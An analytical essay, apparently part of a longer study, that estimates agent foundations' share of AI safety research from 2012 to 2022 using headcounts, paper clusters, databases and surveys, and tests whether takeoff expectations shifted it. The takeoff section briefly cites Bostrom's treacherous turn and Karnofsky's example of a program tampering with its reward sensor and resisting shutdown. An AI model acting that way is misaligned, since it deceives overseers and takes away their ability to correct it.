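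That share covers all of MIRI, but about half of MIRI's research effort at the time was going to its machine learning agenda. Agent foundations therefore had roughly 13 to 19 per cent of technical researchers at the end of 2016. The constant-size figure of 11 per cent for 2017 is not far below this, but only because two mistakes offset each other. It greatly exaggerates the size of the companies' teams, and it counts everyone at MIRI as working on agent foundations.

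Estimates from outside the two surveys also suggest a small field. In a Twitter thread, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017, though he later said the thread's figures were off the top of his head. A Vox article put the number at about 50 in 2020. McAleese collected both estimates in 2022. The linear rule gives 43 and 80 for the same years.

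Neither rule allows a group to shrink, which distorts the estimates for the later part of the decade. MIRI expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020, but the linear rule gives it 8.5 that year and the constant rule gives it ten. If MIRI reached 20 and the linear rule is right about everyone else, MIRI had 22 per cent of technical researchers in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2016 on the same basis. If the Vox figure is right, it had 40 per cent. By 2022, its share had fallen to about 4 per cent in McAleese's direct count, as its staff halved and new groups hired.

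On these figures, most of the decline in MIRI's share happened after early 2020. Open Philanthropy's grants suggest about the same date. The share of agent foundations is harder to track because some of MIRI's researchers worked on its new research directions instead. If 30 to 70 per cent of them did so in 2020, six to 14 people remained for agent foundations, or 7 to 15 per cent of the field.

### AI Watch

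A record of who worked where, and when, would make back-projection unnecessary. The closest is AI Watch, a website that Issa Rice began building in October 2017 to track people, organisations and the positions people have held. Contributors take dates from LinkedIn and from old staff pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of websites. In principle, one can then find the headcount for 2014 by counting the positions that had begun by that year and had not ended.

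Many positions in AI Watch have no start or end date. Without an end date, somebody who left in 2013 stays in every later count. The project checks for people who seem to hold two current positions at the same organisation, but this can't catch someone who held only one position and left. AI Watch also warns that the people it lacks are mostly individual researchers, interns and former staff. Missing former staff lower the totals especially for the early years, when most of them would have worked at MIRI or FHI.

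The site has loose rules for inclusion, and a couple of original blog posts can be enough. Rice also added office managers as well as researchers. The raw total was 778 by 2020, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field two years later. It included many people who were inactive or worked on other risks. Yet in 2022 a commenter found that the Alignment Research Center was missing, along with Wentworth and Mark Xu, a theorist at the center. Gaps like these would make theory's share look too small at the end of the period.

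80,000 Hours used the database to estimate that 300 people were working on existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,500. That interval is too wide to measure the share of one small research programme. AI Watch is more useful for reconstructing a single organisation's staff, such as MIRI's in 2015, where readers can check each entry against an archived staff page.

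### Academics who don't use the label

Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academic research helps with AI safety even though the people doing it have other aims. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the fraction of their work that is relevant:

relevant fraction = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

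C is the fraction of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also makes current systems safer. S is the fraction that is directly about the safety of current systems. SL is the part of all such safety work that would also help to control far more advanced AI.

With invented values of 90 per cent for C, 5 per cent for CS, 2 per cent for S and 10 per cent for SL, the relevant fraction is 0.65 per cent, or 585 of 90,000 academics. Leech also assumed that a unit of this work is worth 80 per cent less than a unit aimed directly at advanced AI, which reduces the 585 to the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. If SL is 1 per cent instead, the equivalent is about 12.

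Both terms contain SL, so the answer is proportional to it, and SL is what supporters of theory and supporters of experiments disagree about. Someone who thinks only agent foundations can make advanced AI safe will put SL near zero, while someone who expects advanced AI to resemble present systems will put it much higher. The method therefore can't provide a neutral denominator for comparing the two programmes.

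Including academics can change the shares substantially. Under linear growth, agent foundations had 12 per cent of technical researchers in 2020. Adding 117 academics to the total cuts that to 5 per cent, and adding all 585 cuts it to 1.5 per cent. Theory's overall share would fall by less, because some of the academics are theorists. Leech's examples of useful academic work include AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and Gödel machines, which are programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. Both date from before 2004, so they are not evidence of how academics divided their time between 2012 and 2022.

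Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as that of explicit safety researchers. One commenter gave the argument some weight but thought explicit safety researchers did around 70 per cent of the valuable work, which implies a discount much steeper than 80 per cent. Leech also had a firmer and much smaller number for explicit safety researchers. He counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and knew that 37 of them were working full time.

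### Counting by agenda and asking researchers

Counting people by research agenda avoids putting a whole organisation in one category. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, which Leech co-wrote in late 2023, counts people this way and has theory as one of its main headings. It describes theory as what "used to be all we could do".

The review's guesses add up to about 70 FTEs for the theory agendas and about 285 for its other three subject headings. The second figure leaves out the entry for "prosaic alignment", the everyday work of training models to behave well, which has roughly 1,000. Theory's share is about 20 per cent without that entry and 5 per cent with it. Neither percentage is precise, because many agendas have a question mark instead of a number and some people appear under more than one agenda.

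Nearly half of the 70 theorists worked on cooperation between AI systems or at Conjecture, and few people would call either kind of work agent foundations. The review also counts four to eight people who use causal models to study agents, some of them at DeepMind. McAleese's table doesn't list this group separately, because it puts all of DeepMind under miscellaneous research, which he describes as mostly empirical. His count for 2022 probably doesn't separate them either.

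Asking researchers what they do would be simpler still, but the best-known survey asked how promising they found various research directions. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers to this survey, which the software company AE Studio ran in 2024. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, and least enthusiastic about theory.

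A person can think evaluations are the most promising direction and still work on theory, so these ratings don't measure how many researchers work in each area. The sample is also unrepresentative. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, and none of the respondents who gave an employer listed MIRI, CHAI or DeepMind. Berg and colleagues themselves warned against concluding that people should give up theory.

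Only about 40 per cent of respondents had been in the field for two years or more, so at most about 50 could describe the field in early 2022 from experience. AE Studio released the anonymised answers, so anyone can separate out that group. But it includes only people who were still in the field in 2024, so it leaves out theorists who left when MIRI's programme shrank.

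## Counting papers and forum posts

Papers and forum posts have dates and authors' names, so an analyst doesn't have to guess how large a group was in 2016 from its size today. The analyst can also sort each piece of research separately instead of giving a whole organisation one label. However, a post someone wrote in an afternoon counts the same as a paper that took ten people a year.

### Five clusters

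In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) counted papers and forum posts from the whole decade. They collected many kinds of text, including books, interviews and newsletters, but mainly analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them.

The team grouped the texts by computer. First, a language model called SPECTER turned the title and abstract of each text into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

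A procedure called k-means then divided the map into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose four texts sit at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line and the centres start at 1 and 2. The text at 1 joins the first centre and the other three join the second. The centres move to the averages of their groups, 1 and 7. The text at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5.

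Analysts have to choose the number of groups. More groups always fit the texts more closely, so analysts usually stop when adding another improves the fit only a little. Kirchner and colleagues stopped at five and acknowledged that the choice is partly subjective.

After the computer had done the sorting, the team also had to name the groups. They looked up who had written most in each one, chose names to suit, and checked them against the most common words. The names therefore reflect the judgement of people who already knew the authors' reputations.

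| Cluster | Subject | Items | Share of all items | Most that its top five authors can have written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 31 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 21 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19 per cent | 13 per cent |
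| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 18 per cent | 29 per cent |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 12 per cent | 18 per cent |

Foundations is the largest cluster, with 31 per cent of all items, or 35 per cent (988 of 2,818) excluding governance. The team labels it "agent foundations" in its appendix, but defines it to include any attempt to base alignment research on clear concepts, which is broader than MIRI's agenda.

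Theory as a whole has a larger share. Kirchner and colleagues describe foundations, value alignment and governance as theoretical research and the other two clusters as applied. Foundations and value alignment together make up 59 per cent of the technical items. This is a rough figure for theory because the computer grouped texts by topic, and the team warned that texts in one cluster need not share a method. An experiment on learning human preferences, for example, could easily have been placed in value alignment.

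The clusters add up to 3,201 items, 356 more than the 2,845 posts and papers that the team set out to analyse, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adding the 372 manuscripts that the team found outside arXiv gives the closest match, 3,217, which is 16 too many, so the clusters may include more sources than the paper describes. Overlap between clusters can't be the cause, because k-means puts each text in exactly one cluster. The team also collected forum posts twice, in March and June 2022, but at a little over 400 posts a year, the 11 weeks in between would add only about 80.

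Removing the 356 surplus items would raise the foundations cluster's share of all items from 31 to 35 per cent if none of them were in that cluster, and lower it to 22 per cent if all of them were. The true share is probably between those two extremes, but the 31 per cent figure is only approximate.

### A few authors and one website

Five people account for up to 444 of the 988 foundations items: Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94), John Wentworth (57) and the pseudonymous Diffractor (44). The total is somewhat lower if they wrote some items together.

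Armstrong is also among the top authors in three other clusters, with 85 more items. Without these five authors' listed work, foundations would have 544 of 2,672 items, or about 20 per cent, so they account for a third of its share. Armstrong alone wrote 7 per cent of the items in the five clusters. In a headcount, he would be one of several hundred researchers, and would be listed under FHI rather than an institute known for agent foundations.

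The other clusters have fewer such authors. In tool alignment, the five most prolific wrote at most 75 of 593 items. Machine learning papers also tend to have more authors than forum posts, most of which have one. If ten theorists each write a post and five four-person teams each write a paper, theory has 67 per cent of the items (10 of 15) but 33 per cent of the authors (10 of 30).

Counts of theoretical and applied work depend as much on where the work was posted as on who wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues found that the three theoretical clusters appeared mainly on the Alignment Forum and the two applied ones mainly on arXiv. They charted the split but didn't print the numbers, so the foundations cluster's share of arXiv papers has to be estimated.

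If at least half of each of the two applied clusters consists of arXiv papers, those clusters contain at least 581 of the 707 arXiv papers, leaving at most 126 for the three theoretical clusters. The foundations cluster can then have no more than 18 per cent of the arXiv papers. If the theoretical clusters divided the 126 in proportion to their size, foundations would have 61, or 9 per cent of the total. Its share of the forum posts would be between 35 and 46 per cent.

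The arXiv estimate is uncertain because 356 extra items remain unexplained. If all of them were arXiv papers, the same reasoning would put the foundations share of arXiv papers at 22 per cent, with a maximum of 45 per cent. Even so, the foundations share is very probably well below its level on the forum.

The Alignment Forum tilted towards theory although its early members wanted to see machine learning research almost as often. Before the forum opened fully, its developers asked 34 people they had invited to try it how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research scored 4.4 and new machine learning research 4.2. But theorists had fewer places to publish than people who ran experiments, who had arXiv and the machine learning conferences for their results.

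The forum figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the 80 Alignment Forum posters in McAleese's 2022 headcount, whom he didn't sort by subject, worked on foundations. Excluding posts by the five prolific authors, roughly 21 to 34 per cent of forum posts were on foundations. If the 80 people divided the same way, 17 to 27 of them worked on foundations. Together with MIRI's researchers, they would make up 10 to 13 per cent of the technical field. This is probably a little high, since the posts go back years before 2022 and the cluster is broader than agent foundations.

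### The share over time

Kirchner and colleagues also charted each cluster's share by date, again without printing the figures. They described foundations as the historical origin of the field and said the other clusters grew later. The 31 per cent share for foundations is an average over the whole period, so it is a poor guide to the field in 2022. A share that started higher must later have fallen below that average. For example, foundations would have 31 per cent overall if they supplied half of the first 1,000 items and 22 per cent of the next 2,200.

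It is hard to tell how far the share fell, because the data are skewed at both ends of the decade. The early posts come largely from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened in March 2015 for technical discussion of its agent foundations research agenda (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Under the forum's rules, recent advances in machine learning were off topic, as was anything that nobody could yet model mathematically.

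The Alignment Forum replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2018, with a trial version in July and a full launch in October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, explained that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and that researchers with other approaches needed to be in touch. The developers copied some posts from LessWrong, but the announcement doesn't mention moving the old forum's posts.

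Posts from the old Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) were moved to the Alignment Forum. In a thread on *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform*, a user reported that an old link to a post on decision theory no longer worked, and a site maintainer replied that it should lead to the same post on the Alignment Forum. *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, a complaint written for the old forum, is now on LessWrong too. Kirchner and colleagues collected every Alignment Forum post they could find except event notices, so their data should include the imported posts, but the paper doesn't give a count.

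The import inflates the early share of agent foundations. A researcher at OpenAI in 2016 had no reason to post experiments on a forum where they weren't welcome, and a count of that forum's posts would find almost nothing but agent foundations. *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong* complained that many researchers had begun posting on LessWrong instead. Its author had hoped the forum would attract the whole field, not just people around MIRI. One person who replied had stayed away because they assumed the forum was for "pages of equations". Some of the change in topics around 2018 may therefore reflect a more welcoming website rather than a change in what people were working on.

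Single events can also distort the numbers. On the day the trial version of the new site opened, readers wondered why so many posts had suddenly appeared. MIRI was running a summer programme, and the participants had spent the day writing up their ideas for the site. A similar effort the year before had produced about two posts. A monthly count would make this writing exercise look like a jump in research.

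arXiv papers are missing from the later years of the decade. The team noticed that their number fell steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising, and suspected a gap in their own collection because they had built it from a list compiled in 2020. Missing machine learning papers would make foundations look like a larger share of the work in the years when experiments were supposed to be taking over.

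To find the missing papers, the team trained a program to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite. They ran it on arXiv's whole artificial intelligence section and kept everything that scored above 75 per cent. This brought in 4,621 papers, more than six times the original 707. With these included, the number of papers per year rose about as fast as the number of posts.

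The team didn't sort the 4,621 new papers into the five clusters. If none of them belonged in foundations, that cluster's share would fall from 31 to 13 per cent (988 of 7,822). But the program was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers merely cite, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. It easily rejected papers on quantum physics, a much less demanding test. Many of the new papers probably weren't alignment research, and some of the others fell between foundations and agent alignment on the map, so they may have been partly theoretical. If a third of the new papers were alignment research and none belonged in foundations, the cluster's share would be 21 per cent.

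The imported posts exaggerate the decline in foundations work, while the missing papers hide part of it. These errors don't cancel predictably, so the clusters are better evidence of where people published than of when the balance between theory and empirical work shifted.

### A database built from organisations' lists

The 2020 list behind the arXiv papers came from a database of safety research that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released that December. They asked safety organisations for their publications, searched existing reviews, and read through the results. They tried to cover all formal safety work from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations, including MIRI, CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and found about 360 items. Formal work here means journal articles, conference papers, books, reports and manuscripts, but not blog posts. The database also includes about 570 other items, which they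 collected less systematically.

Technical papers linked to the 17 organisations fell by almost a third in 2020, while papers from everyone else increased:

| Formal technical papers | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a safety organisation | 73 | 50 |
| Not linked to one | 19 | 32 |
| All | 92 | 82 |

Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation for the fall. A recent year always looks thinner at first, because organisations often learn of their own researchers' papers late and review articles can't list papers that appear after them. But the same delays should have affected research on strategy and policy, which didn't fall. Most of the shortfall was in conference papers, which the pandemic might explain, except that conference papers on strategy and policy increased. With blog posts included, the number of technical items rose from 125 to 161. If technical researchers were writing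 more posts and fewer papers, a database of papers would show a decline even while the field grew.

The database has only two subject categories, technical research and everything else. The first includes logical uncertainty, decision theory, corrigibility and the robustness of neural networks, so the database doesn't directly show what share of the work is on agent foundations.

Counting papers by organisation is an imperfect substitute for counting them as theory or empirical work. Riedel and Deibel divided credit for each paper equally among the organisations behind it, so a joint paper by CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI would give each a third. This is a reasonable way to compare published output. They listed CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, but not MIRI, as the largest producers of technical papers.

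MIRI's absence is weak evidence of how much agent foundations research people were doing, because by then MIRI kept most of its results private. Apart from some blog posts, its only entries for 2020 were papers it had released years earlier that had just been formally published. One was "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares. It had been available since at least 2017, but the database moves a paper to its publication year once a journal prints it, so a reader of the 2020 figures would take it for new work.

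Papers by theorists elsewhere cause the opposite error. Armstrong's proofs count towards FHI, and DeepMind's mathematical papers are in the same total as its experiments. The split by organisation can show how much formal work each group released and, to some extent, which groups worked together, but finding the share of theory requires reading and sorting the papers again. The database includes titles, abstracts and links, so this would be manageable for the 360 items.

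### Which robustness papers count

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, objected soon after the release that the database favoured work from well-known organisations. He compared two 2019 papers with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included AugMix, which presented a way to train image classifiers to cope with distorted pictures and had co-authors at DeepMind. It left out a paper with no DeepMind co-authors that set out a standard test of how well classifiers cope with such distortions. That paper had four times as many citations as AugMix and would have topped the list for 2019.

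Steinhardt named other omissions, including papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen on proving that small changes to an image can't alter a network's decision. He thought the bias would most affect junior doctoral students. He said Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan would be at or near the top in citations for most years if the database covered all their safety work.

Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, since small groups answered his emails more readily. He also defended leaving such papers out. The database was meant to include a paper only if the risks of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) had directly motivated it, and to exclude papers that people would probably have written anyway. He thought Hendrycks's papers were borderline at best under that rule. He added the papers Steinhardt had named but expected the next review to remove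 them.

Steinhardt answered that applying this rule consistently would also remove about half of DeepMind's papers, since they dealt with almost the same problems and some built on Wong's. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of those. Steinhardt thought the rule would also exclude most of the CHAI papers.

He then offered a thought experiment. If a few people at MIRI had worked on verifying neural networks and academics had ignored them, their papers would surely have gone into the database. In reality, early papers by Wong, Raghunathan and their co-authors persuaded many academics to take up the subject, and the rule excluded those papers because the subject had become popular.

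Riedel accepted the logic and concluded that the hypothetical MIRI papers should be left out too. He admitted that non-experts can more easily recognise a paper as relevant if it mentions advanced AI. He said that he couldn't judge which early papers had been important and that he was running the database in his spare time.

The dispute affects theory's share of the count. MIRI's papers on trusting a smarter successor easily pass Riedel's test, because hardly anyone outside AI safety would have written them, while robustness papers pass or fail depending on who wrote them. Suppose 20 of the 92 technical papers from 2019 were theory, or 22 per cent. Adding 50 robustness papers by academics, as Steinhardt wanted, would lower theory's share to 14 per cent. Removing 20 robustness papers by safety organisations, as Riedel's test requires, would raise it to 28 per cent. Either correction would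 make the database more consistent, but theory's share would be twice as large under Riedel's as under Steinhardt's.

Steinhardt was right that the original selection was inconsistent, and Riedel largely agreed. Riedel wanted to count only work motivated by safety, which still suits a comparison of theory and experiments within the field, but it is often impossible to tell the motive from a title and abstract.

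Kirchner and colleagues partly corrected the omission by adding papers from other lists, so their count covers a wider range of work than the database it started from. Steinhardt and Hendrycks are the two most prolific authors in the count's tool alignment cluster.

### The large machine learning conferences

In 2026 a team used a language model to assess the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The team classified 2,328 of them as AI safety and sorted these into 17 subjects. Interpretability had 657 papers and agent foundations had 27, or 1.2 per cent of the safety papers.

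This figure mostly reflects papers from 2023 or later, which make up 95 per cent of the safety papers. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, 26 in 2020, 31 in 2021 and 48 in 2022, a total of 114. The total of 27 papers on agent foundations doesn't show how many appeared by 2022. If they were spread evenly among the safety papers, only one or two did. If all 27 did, they made up 24 per cent of the safety papers in those four years.

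The 2019 figures also show how little safety research reached these conferences. Riedel and Deibel counted 92 formal technical papers for that year, ten times as many as the conferences had. They used different inclusion rules, so the comparison is loose, but most of the formal work was clearly in workshops, journals, reports and unpublished manuscripts, and researchers wrote blog posts as well.

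Theory was especially likely to appear outside machine learning conferences, and many theorists had little reason to submit to them. Reviewers at these conferences look for results about learning systems, and the conferences typically accept only 20 to 30 per cent of submissions. A paper on how an ideal agent should choose is better suited to a philosophy journal, and an early, informal version is best suited to a forum.

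Some kinds of empirical work also rarely appeared at these conferences. The same count includes nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and five on "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Both subjects are experimental and became well known among safety researchers, so a low count at these conferences is weak evidence that few people worked on a subject.

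In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. By 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent. The growth came mainly from researchers outside the groups covered by the budget and headcount figures, so agent foundations' share of conference papers could fall even if nobody already in AI safety changed subject.

This problem is worse for keyword counts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers on training models from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The number rose largely because companies and academics adopted the method as a standard way to build useful products.

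Some surveys of the literature leave out agent foundations. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), written for readers at a policy research centre in Washington, covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Those are sensible choices for a survey of machine learning, but anyone who treated its totals as the whole of AI safety would conclude that agent foundations had a share of zero.

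Counting only forum posts, by contrast, overstates the share of work on foundations. *You should go to ML conferences* gives a personal guess that conferences contain two to three times as much applied safety research as LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. If a forum has 40 posts on foundations and 60 on applied work, and conferences add 150 applied papers, the share of foundations falls from 40 to 16 per cent. A correction that large makes sense only for recent years. The three conferences had nine safety papers in 2019, and adding those to the hundreds of forum posts from that period would hardly change the share.

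## Whether changing takeoff expectations moved the balance

Agent foundations lost much of its share of technical safety work between 2014 and 2016, and more after early 2020. One possible reason is that people stopped expecting a fast takeoff, which would have made experiments on current systems look more useful. This explanation works only if expectations changed before the research did and the change led somebody to fund or study something different.

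### When expectations changed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the most detailed early case for worrying about AI. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) argued that the book's conclusions depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. After such a jump, one system could be far enough ahead of its rivals to dominate the world, and people would have no chance to make it safe by trial and error. A system might also behave well while weak and turn on its makers once strong, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. If abilities grew gradually, weaker systems would probably try something similar first and get caught.

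The main challenge to the idea of a sudden jump in AI progress came in February 2018, when Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* and AI Impacts published a review of the arguments, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. Chess programs, for instance, made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified only about five such jumps.

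AI Impacts then looked for reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that once somebody has built a human-level system, they can quickly make a huge number of copies. But this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without dramatic effects, because each copy replaces a player that was almost as good. Another is that AI could speed up AI research, and so its own improvement. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to take over. It found none of the arguments convincing but considered the question open.

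Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, yet humans are far more powerful, so a small improvement near human level might make an enormous difference. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skills like doing science, whereas developers will make every intermediate AI system as useful as they can. He accepted that gradual progress has exceptions and named nuclear weapons as the biggest.

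Neither Christiano nor Katja Grace thought they were describing a consensus. Christiano wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with him. Grace, in AI Impacts' *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, thought that many people who had considered the question still gave a substantial probability to one project or system suddenly pulling far ahead. She called the debate "disappointing in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind". Both were arguing for the gradual view and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition, so their accounts are good evidence that many safety researchers still took fast takeoff seriously in early 2018.

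Opinion seems to have moved over the next two years. Fourteen months after the two essays, Gloor wrote in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019) that he had found no convincing reply from an established researcher, and that the longer this went on, the less likely he thought it was that the fast side was right. When LessWrong users later nominated the best posts of 2018, one wrote under Christiano's post that its arguments had shifted many people's opinions significantly. Another had moved quite strongly towards gradual takeoff, but "from a position of ignorance", so this person had no earlier view to give up. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace said people had told her that her list of arguments was particularly useful.

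In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff speeds* at length and disputed its framing, in one of the conversations that MIRI released late that year. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary written for a competition at Berkeley, contrasts Yudkowsky, who expected something like a phase transition around human level, with Christiano, who expected continuous progress. Yet Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The change between 2018 and 2021 was in how confident people were.

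Doubting that AI progress will jump is also easily confused with expecting a slow takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates discontinuous progress from progress that is continuous but very fast. If an AI system's abilities double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, progress accelerates without ever jumping. But the first five doublings take a little over 23 months, and all the later ones fit into the next three weeks. Someone persuaded by AI Impacts that jumps are rare could still expect this. Bostrom's own argument was about this kind of accelerating feedback, so a person could agree with much of it without believing in a jump.

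### What surveys measured

Nobody surveyed safety researchers about takeoff every year between 2012 and 2022, and the closest substitute is a single survey that asked how their views had changed. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 researchers at MIRI, CHAI, FHI, Open Philanthropy and other organisations in August 2020, and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause.

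One scenario in the survey, named after Bostrom's book, was that a single system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. Half of the respondents gave it a probability between 5 and 20 per cent. Respondents were not confident in their answers, rating their certainty at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine per cent had lowered their estimate for this scenario since their first year in the field.

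That is about 52 people, if every respondent answered the question. The share of the whole group who had lowered their estimates would be between 39 per cent, if none of the 60 non-respondents had done so, and 83 per cent, if all of them had. So the result is fairly strong evidence that many researchers had become less focused on Bostrom's scenario, even if the people who replied were unusual.

It is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents may have raised their estimates for other scenarios without finding fast takeoff any less plausible. For example, someone might at first give a 10 per cent chance to a takeover by one fast-improving system and a 2 per cent chance to all other AI catastrophes combined. If a catastrophe happens, the chance that it was the fast takeover is 10/12, or 83 per cent. A few years later, after reading more about wars and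 misuse of AI, the person raises the 2 per cent to 15 per cent. The 83 per cent then falls to 10/25, or 40 per cent, although the person expects fast takeoff as much as before. This may well have happened often, because almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

The answers also cover different periods, since one person's first year might have been 2010 and another's 2018. Many of the organisations on the list worked on policy or strategy, so their staff never had to choose between proofs and experiments.

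Surveys of AI experts in general can't reliably show how expectations changed. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which Müller and Bostrom asked 550 people about AI. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7 per cent. With a gap that large, differences between surveys of different people in different years would mostly reflect who was sampled.

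Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 experts in 2016–2017 and asked some questions about an intelligence explosion. The survey is useful for learning what machine learning researchers expected, but it can't show whether the people choosing between agent foundations and machine learning safety had changed their minds. There were only about 18 to 28 technical safety researchers at the end of 2016, so they would have made up less than 2 per cent of the sample even if it had included all of them.

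### Money moved first

The timing is a serious problem for the takeoff explanation. Technical safety spending outside MIRI rose from almost nothing in 2014 to about $2.9 million in 2016. MIRI's share of the total had fallen to 38 per cent more than a year before Christiano and AI Impacts published their takeoff essays. FLI's first grants, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI's machine learning agenda also came before the essays.

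The essays also had no visible effect in the two years after they appeared. MIRI had roughly the same share of technical researchers in early 2020 as at the end of 2016, and in February 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant so far. The second decline came after the essays and at about the time of the 2020 survey, so takeoff expectations could have contributed to it. The published arguments came too late to cause the first decline.

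Funders might have believed in slow takeoff before the best-known essays about it appeared. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the subject in 2008, and Astral Codex Ten describes *Takeoff speeds* as partly a return to Hanson's arguments. Christiano was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers by 2016, so its staff could have heard his case early.

Open Philanthropy's publications from the time give little support to the idea that changing takeoff expectations moved the balance. In an early investigation of AI risk, written after Elon Musk's gift to FLI, Open Philanthropy thought it possible that progress "could be surprisingly rapid", leaving society unprepared. In 2016 Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why he wanted to make the subject a priority. He wrote that rapid and unexpected progress could make the risks worse,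 but his argument did not depend on the speed of progress. One of his examples was a program that learns to tamper with the sensor reporting its reward, then avoids being switched off so that it can keep doing so. This could happen whether takeoff was fast or slow.

Karnofsky did use speed to set priorities elsewhere in the same post. He expected to spend less effort on unemployment caused by automation than on accidents and misuse, partly because unemployment would probably develop gradually and give people time to respond. He did not apply this reasoning to the choice between theory and experiments.

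### Newcomers and people who switched

A change in beliefs is most likely to affect the balance by leading people to switch between theory and empirical work. But either kind's share can also fall because new people choose the other, and most of the early growth came from new people. According to AI Impacts, more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme by 2016, up from little more than MIRI and FHI two years earlier.

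A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose there were 23 technical researchers, the middle of the estimated range, at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven of them and put about half of its effort into machine learning. DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had around 4.5 full-time equivalents.

| Assumption | Researchers in agent foundations | Share of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of MIRI's effort goes to machine learning, as it did | 3.5 | 15 per cent |
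| Everyone at MIRI stays with agent foundations | 7 | 30 per cent |
| Everyone at MIRI and the companies works on agent foundations | 11.5 | 50 per cent |

Agent foundations had made up nearly all technical safety research in 2014, so its share fell by about 85 percentage points. The bottom row counts every company researcher as someone who had given up agent foundations. This greatly overstates switching. AI Impacts reported that several researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and FLI, but FHI and FLI were not agent foundations groups. Even so, switching accounts for only 35 of the 85 points. The other 50 come from people in universities and elsewhere who had never worked on agent foundations.

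Newcomers mattered even more after 2020. That year MIRI had about 20 researchers, or 22 per cent of the technical field, assuming other groups grew steadily. By 2022 it had ten researchers and 4 per cent. If it had kept all 20, its share would still have fallen to 7 per cent, because so many other people had joined the field. The loss of MIRI's staff therefore explains only about three points of the 18-point fall.

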